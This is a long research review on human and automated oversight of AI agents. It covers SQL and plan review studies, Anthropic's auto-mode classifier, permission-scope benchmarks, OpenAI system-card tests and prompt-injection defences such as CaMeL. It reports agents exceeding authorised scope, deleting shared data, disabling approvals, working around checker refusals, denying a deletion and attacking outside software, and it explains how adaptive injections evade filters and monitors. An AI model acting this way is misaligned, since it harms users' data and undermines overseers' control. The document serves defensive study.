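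The commands were also plainly dangerous, so an attentive tester could recognise the problem. Query A from the deletion example looks routine, and a manager would need to know how SQL treats missing values to see what it leaves out. People would probably catch even fewer errors of that kind. A classifier might miss them too, because it would have to know whether this manager wants to remove customers who have never ordered. The experiment therefore supports using classifiers to stop commands that almost nobody would want, but it provides little evidence about subtle mismatches with one user's intent.

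### Queries that run and look right

People who know SQL should be more likely to spot a subtle error. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 analysts and graduate students the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about which columns to use. Ten of them wrote SQL by hand. The other ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o that wrote a query and showed it to them to check and edit before running it.

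The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got only 46% of their answers right, compared with 64% for the people who wrote their own queries. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The 46% includes one participant whose tool timed out on 11 questions, and without that person the figure is 50%.

Of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams, which gave 39 instead of 21, with no sign of a problem on the screen.

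The study can't show how often people caught such errors, because the software didn't save the model's first version of each query. A correct final answer could mean that the model was right from the start or that the user fixed a mistake. A wrong one could even mean that the user broke a correct query.

*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues gave 16 people complex queries to debug, so the participants knew from the start that each query was wrong. They could use ChatGPT, with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, on three of their four tasks and only a search engine on the other. They finished 37 of 59 attempts, and in 13 of those 37 (35%) they submitted a query that was still wrong.

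Of the 32 queries that participants finished with ChatGPT, 23 were correct (72%). When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the tasks directly, it fixed 90% to 100% of the queries. Missing information may explain part of the gap. Only five of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL gave the model access to the full query, the task and the database's columns. Some participants withheld details because they wanted a hint, not a full solution.

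Sullivan and colleagues measured how well people repair a query after a warning, and noticing an error without one is probably harder. A direct test would mix wrong queries with correct ones and count how many of each people approve. Neither study did this, so it remains unclear how often SQL users catch wrong queries when nothing signals the error.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise two earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether explanations help. In the first, Ning and colleagues gave users a step-by-step explanation of a query, a diagram or a dialogue about possible errors. None of these led to significantly more correct answers or faster work than letting people edit the SQL. The second tested SQLucid, which links each part of an explanation to the matching part of the query and lets users edit the explanation. In this test, with 30 people,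 SQLucid's users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two other tools. That difference may reflect SQLucid's advantages over those tools more than the value of explanations in general.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar design for temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time. Suppose two processes must never have access to the same resource at once. The tool pairs the phrase "do not hold at the same time" with the formula !(g0 & g1), where g0 and g1 mean that the first and second process have access. The user can correct a wrong pair, and the model then rewrites the whole formula.

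Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate. The tool's first formula had the intended meaning in 16 cases (44%), so users would often have something to correct. Better pairs can help. When Cosler and colleagues gave a weaker model a stronger model's pairs, it correctly translated 4 of 11 sentences that it had previously got wrong. They didn't test whether people notice a wrong pair.

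Explanations can improve understanding without clearly improving the result. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested Pista, an Excel agent that pauses after each step to explain what it did, show the formula and let the user change that step. Sixteen people completed one financial task with Pista and another with a plain version that made all the changes at once and then summarised them.

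| | Pista | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Relevant points in participants' accounts of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. The number of problems found includes some that the software detected itself. The experiment gives little evidence that step-by-step explanations help users catch more errors, though with 16 people it could easily miss a moderate improvement.

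Participants also trusted Pista more, and one said that this made thorough checking feel less necessary. An explanation that increases trust without increasing accuracy could lead people to approve more wrong actions.

### Plans that sound plausible

An agent can also present a plan before it starts. Reviewing one plan takes less effort than approving dozens of commands, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch errors.

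*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch an agent's errors when asked to confirm its work, using 248 participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5. Each person worked on six simulated everyday tasks, three with flawed plans and three with correct ones. Of the four groups of participants, two could edit the plan and two could not. Within each pair, one group approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while the other let it run automatically.

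Everyone was asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the answers of the two groups that couldn't edit, because everyone in those groups saw the same plans. The last column shows how often the agent got the task right when it ran without help.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Correct result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 11% and 20% | 0% |
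| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 21% and 11% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 10% and 3% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | correct | 6% and 3% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 13% and 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 19% and 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their answers gave almost no information about which plans had flaws.

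Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. The credit card plan, for example, still usually led to the right result. The currency task is a clearer test because its plan always failed. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 80% of people in both groups trusted the plan.

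Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. A few people repaired the currency plan, which raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%, but others damaged correct plans. On the alarm task without step-by-step approval, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan.

Approving each action helped most on the Japan trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, approving each action raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23%. More than three quarters still got a wrong result, although they had the request in front of them and could reject the agent's choice. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% right, and the differences weren't significant. Current agents write better plans than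 GPT-3.5, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people read it more critically. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, and a second considered what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

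People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who got no questions. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct assessment were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either kind of question works better than showing the plan alone. Participants rated both kinds together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

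### When to ask

The timing of a check affects how much work an error causes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing when an agent should pause for approval. The method calculates the schedule with the lowest expected total time, using the chance that each step is correct and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the steps after it.

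Suppose an agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each to fill a shopping basket, and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 8, the extra check takes time without saving any.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The extra checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. As in the shopping example, the benefit depended on when the error occurred. The schedule shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5%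 when it came late.

These results measure time and preference, not how many errors people missed. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The method also assumes that users recognise every error when they check. Anthropic's testers were much less reliable than that, and they got worse as they saw more prompts, so adding checks could make each one less effective.

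Zhou and colleagues' method also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. If a step can't be undone, the user has to check it before it runs, even if a later check would save time on average.

### Concrete examples to accept or reject

In Sullivan and colleagues' study, 13 of the 16 participants imagined specific rows of data and worked out what the faulty query would do with them. A system can do part of this work by choosing the example and asking the user only about the result. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced this approach with TiCoder. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tested it with programmers. It works as follows:

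1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. Software runs every test on every program. For each test, it divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail, then divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0.
3. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the output is right.
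4. It removes the programs that contradict the user's answer, then repeats the process with the remaining ones.

Take again the five candidate queries for the deletion request, three like A and two like B. A test with a customer who ordered in June scores 0 because all five queries keep that account. A test that expects the deletion of a customer who has never ordered scores 2/3, because two queries pass and three fail. A version of TiCoder for databases would therefore ask:

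```text
Before:  customer 4, no orders
After:   no accounts

Is this the right result?   yes / no / undefined
```

If the manager answers "yes", TiCoder removes the three queries that behave like A. If the answer is "no", it removes the two that behave like B. An answer of "undefined" removes nothing and is for cases that should never occur, such as an account without an order in a shop that creates accounts only at the first purchase.

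The manager doesn't have to read SQL or think of the missing case, because the question points to it. But like equivalence checking, the method can't expose a mistake that all the candidates share, because the test would then score 0.

#### TiCoder's experiment with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach on 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each person completed three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had one correct program and four faulty ones, which GPT-3.5 had written. The participants had to find the correct program or say that none was correct.

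The first assistant showed all five programs. The second began by asking the user whether the results of two tests were right. The third showed only the test inputs and asked the user to supply the outputs. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that were inconsistent with the user's answers, which left three or four if the answers were correct.

| Assistant | Correct choices | Average time | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
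|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all the programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether a result is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the right result | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the increase to 64% is not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental workload that participants reported, and neither made the tasks take longer.

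Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from. But a random guess is right 33% of the time among three programs and 20% among five, so this alone can't explain a gain of 44 percentage points. The researchers also selected tests that exposed at least one faulty program, and in ordinary use the model may not write such a test. The tasks were small and clearly described, so the experiment mainly measured whether people can recognise code that matches a known goal. It didn't test people who had an ambiguous request of their own.

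One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it. So a yes-or-no question may be easier partly because it suggests an answer, which is a risk when that answer is wrong.

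A wrong answer does more harm in TiCoder than in an ordinary discussion, because TiCoder removes every program that contradicts the user's answer, including the correct one. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure.

They also tested TiCoder on two larger sets of programming tasks, with four models and a simulated user. After up to five questions, the share of tasks whose first suggested program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. The simulated user consulted the reference program and always answered correctly, so real users would probably gain less.

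## Records from deployed coding and browsing agents

Users of deployed agents usually see a raw command with a button to approve it, rather than the kind of concrete test case that helped TiCoder's participants, and they nearly always approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March 2026, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's confirmation prompts. Anthropic puts the rate at 97% in its August announcement.

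A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 3% of commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97%. The rate becomes worrying only alongside evidence that people approve commands they should refuse, such as the experiment in which testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people who approve commands without reading them still read plans.

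Many commands run without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can run any other command. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

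### How Anthropic's action classifier works

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an action classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. Each proposed action goes through these steps:

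1. Actions that only read or search files run without review, as do actions that match a user's narrow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can normally undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt.
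4. If the first stage objects, a second stage receives the same input, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. The software removes the agent's prose so that claims such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" can't lead the classifier to approve a call. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

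Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on real cases of overstepping when it was also given the agent's prose and the call results. When given only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found "job abc123" in a list or made it up, if the user never mentioned that name. In the deletion example, the classifier would receive the manager's sentence and query A but not the table, so it couldn't determine whether any customers lack an order date.

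Anthropic has since added some information about the agent's environment to the classifier's input. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, the input now includes which changes are at risk. When the agent is about to upload code, the input includes whether the destination is public or private.

### Accuracy on real calls

Anthropic tested the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

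| | False rejections among 10,000 real calls | False acceptances among 52 overstepping actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false rejections but more than doubles the false acceptances. Even so, if one call in 1,000 oversteps, then in 10,000 calls the classifier would stop about 40 harmless ones and about 8 of the 10 that overstep. Most of these false rejections don't affect the user, because the agent tries another way.

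The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a query that leaves out some customers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. In one case, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier detected the force-push but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic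 tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

This is another form of the gap between intent and request. The classifier has to determine which actions a short phrase covers, even though the user may never have thought about force-pushes.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with unclear scope. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". For each request, a reference answer lists the items the agent may change. Right next to these items are very similar ones that it must leave alone.

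The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged which of them went beyond the reference answer, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Out of scope but allowed | In scope but blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

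Part of the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the file edits. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in text files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead, and auto mode doesn't review such edits. In a real company, editing a local list would rarely delete anything from cloud storage, so the test probably exaggerates this problem. The test is more realistic for projects whose files directly control servers or data processing.

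Even among the actions it checked, the classifier let 70% of the out-of-scope ones through. Ji and colleagues note that this rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure either. Anthropic collected cases from everyday work. AmPermBench is a stress test that deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets close together, so it can't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

The stress test does cast doubt on some of Anthropic's examples, though. The engineering article lists "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" among the vague requests after which the classifier should block a deletion. In the stress test, the classifier allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs. It caught bulk deletions somewhat more often than deletions of a single wrong item, though partly because of the mix of tasks.

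Auto mode also made little difference to the final outcome. With it on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks without touching anything it shouldn't, compared with 29.7% when it ran without any checks.

### The effect of stating the scope

A third reason for the high miss rates is that many requests omit the rule they are supposed to convey. In some versions, the user asks the agent to remove "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", yet the reference answer still forbids cancelling a colleague's job. A checker that reads only the request has no basis for flagging that cancellation.

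In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker. Claude Code's checker allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's allowed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's allowed 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than in-scope ones.

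Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier calls. The researchers then wrote a sentence stating the missing rule, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, the test environment and the login component. They submitted the same actions to the checkers again, with and without this sentence.

| Checker | False acceptances, original request | With the rule | False rejections, original request | With the rule |
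|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence reduced both kinds of error, which is unusual because making a checker stricter normally reduces one kind and increases the other. The first column also shows that the verdicts vary. The same 24 Claude Code actions led to 13 false acceptances in the live run, 16 in this test and 10 in another.

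Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With the original requests, GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the smaller default model. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 made one false acceptance, compared with ten for the default model, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and the software counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false rejections rose from 23 to 134.

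Anthropic removes call results from its classifier's input, but these results helped the checker once the rule was explicit. Across ten settings with nine models, showing the checker the results with the original requests left false acceptances at about 60%. With the rule added, the results cut false acceptances from 9% to 2%. The gain was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only an identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Removing call results to protect against hostile text therefore also removes information that can reduce false acceptances, as the branch and job examples show.

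A checker can also approve an action that it has rated as poorly authorised. Codex's checker rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In one run with the rule added, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

Giving the rule to the agent worked even better. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These are best-case results, because the researchers took each rule from the reference answer. A real user would have to think of the rule first, and the experiment didn't test incomplete or mistaken rules.

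*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with other harmless tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agents and models. Its method searches for situations that provoke overstepping, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

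### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had consented to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live company database.

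Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety software flags. Suppose serious harm occurs in 6 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes. If the software flags 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the rate of serious harm is the same. The software might well flag more auto mode sessions for minor problems, because the agent can work for longer without stopping.

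Users also chose their own mode. Someone may choose manual approval because they work on a live database, where there are more opportunities for serious harm. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions. Anthropic's figures still show that manual approval did not prevent all serious, unrequested harm.

### OpenAI's tests before release

OpenAI trains its agents to decide when to ask the user for approval. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that could browse the web and use a terminal, the agent asked for approval before 91.0% of relevant actions. OpenAI calls this share "confirmation recall" and believes flaws in the test made the figure too low. Among critical actions, recall was 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to access permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

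Recall doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Such questions could teach users to approve without reading. Recall also measures only whether the agent asked, not whether the user's answer prevented a mistake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures outcomes instead. The tests take place in realistic office software and include ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Each task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask.

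| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | With policy | GPT-6 Astra | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but barely changed the newer one's. The newer model did better without the policy than the older one did with it, so the choice of model mattered more here than the instruction to ask. Unauthorised transactions remained among the most common failures, even though the policy specifically requires approval for purchases.

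Automatic review shows a similar pattern. In a related benchmark from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex's checker reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 9.5% without a checker, but OpenAI chose the tasks and didn't test Claude with Anthropic's classifier.

Blocking an action also helps only if the agent doesn't then get around the block. In OpenAI's tests of what its models do after the checker refuses an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the software they were using gave a warning such as "access denied", GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

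#### A simulation with real tasks

To estimate how often models overstep in more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex. Each model being tested continued the conversation from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations, or about one in 1,600, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

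In one of the flagged cases, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. GPT-6 Astra set it up but gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. In another, the user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, the model wrote the accounts directly into the database. Both actions served the user's goal, and a check of the result alone might have passed them.

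The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says has become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from cases the monitor missed. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older model. But when OpenAI excluded all tasks with such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than the older model.

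The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope in simulated security exercises. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked or tried to deceive outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

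### Incidents in which agents destroyed data

In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and deleted them. Every command was valid, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the request could be read either way.

In another entry, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. The mistake was in a value the agent supplied itself, like the wrong arguments in the function-calling benchmarks.

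Users have also reported losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper about safer file systems for agents, lists a complaint that Claude Code deleted the specification file it was working from and then denied any knowledge of it. *SNARE* refers to public incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases. Such complaints rarely include the full conversation, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misread the request or understood it but made a mistake later.

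Anthropic's August announcement also describes some near misses. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and to delete resources that hundreds of graphics processors were using to train models, but the classifier blocked the commands. In another session, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier could catch that mismatch because the request included the words "read-only", whereas "clean up old branches" doesn't indicate whether to include the shared copies.

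## Tests with adversarial inputs

Most of the incidents in the previous section were mistakes by an agent trying to help, but a check can also face adversarial inputs. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). A request's wording can mislead the check, or change in ways that shouldn't affect the result. Training can also teach the model that writes the action to satisfy the check instead of the user.

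### Why the specification should come only from the request

Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to summarise this week's customer emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address. Software could derive a specification from the manager's request alone, allowing the agent only to read emails and reply to the manager. The attacker can influence what the agent tries to do but can't change what this specification allows. If the check also takes the emails as input, text that misleads the agent may also cause the check to pass an action the manager didn't ask for.

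Filters that scan incoming text for hidden instructions have this weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote each attack up to six times, based only on which earlier versions had worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, first with the fixed attacks that come with the AgentDojo tasks and then with adapted ones.

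| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | a classifier filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | a classifier filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | a model removes instructions from incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | a plan limits the agent, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attacks. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from its planner, was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

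Progent, a defense against prompt injection, limits which tools an agent may call, but a language model writes the limits and can loosen them after reading outside text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) targeted that model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. With a small open-weight agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the targeted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The targeted attack may have been weak, since the milder wording it used to fool Progent probably also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

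### How CaMeL fixes the program in advance

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, CaMeL turns the request into this program:

```python
email = get_last_email()
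address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow")
```

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes the program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the email as untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model can't call any tools.
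4. The interpreter gives the address the email's label, because the address came from the email.
5. Before the program sends anything, a policy checks the labels. If the recipient isn't a trusted address, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

Hostile text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design, which separated the two models but had no labels, was vulnerable to that attack.

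### CaMeL's results and its cost in completed tasks

With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results. No attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later tests found much larger drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL with its policies on and off, using AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life.

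| Tasks | Model | Completed in the comparison run | Completed with full CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original results | o3 | 84% (no defence) | 77% |
| AgentDojo, banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% (CaMeL without policies) | 37.5% |
| AgentDojo, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% (CaMeL without policies) | 37.5% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% (no defence) | 0% |

CaMeL failed every AgentDyn task because each one requires the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, such as a checkout page that requires the user to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but CaMeL completed no tasks, so an attacker had little to hijack. The open-ended tasks were also hard for other defences. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of them and Progent 7%.

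In the banking tests, fixing the program in advance provided most of the security. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the user's task never called for the step that the attack needed. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. The policies therefore stopped very few attacks, and they nearly halved the number of completed tasks. All the attacks were fixed in advance, though, so the policies might matter more against an attacker who adapts.

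CaMeL can also block harmless plans and allow wrong ones when no attacker is present. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL's policies blocked 26 plans and allowed 71, of which 22 (31%) didn't do what the user had asked. CaMeL's designers never meant it to catch such mistakes, and a stronger planning model would probably make fewer of them.

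CaMeL also seems to reduce task completion less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 tasks for teams of agents. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### What CaMeL doesn't protect

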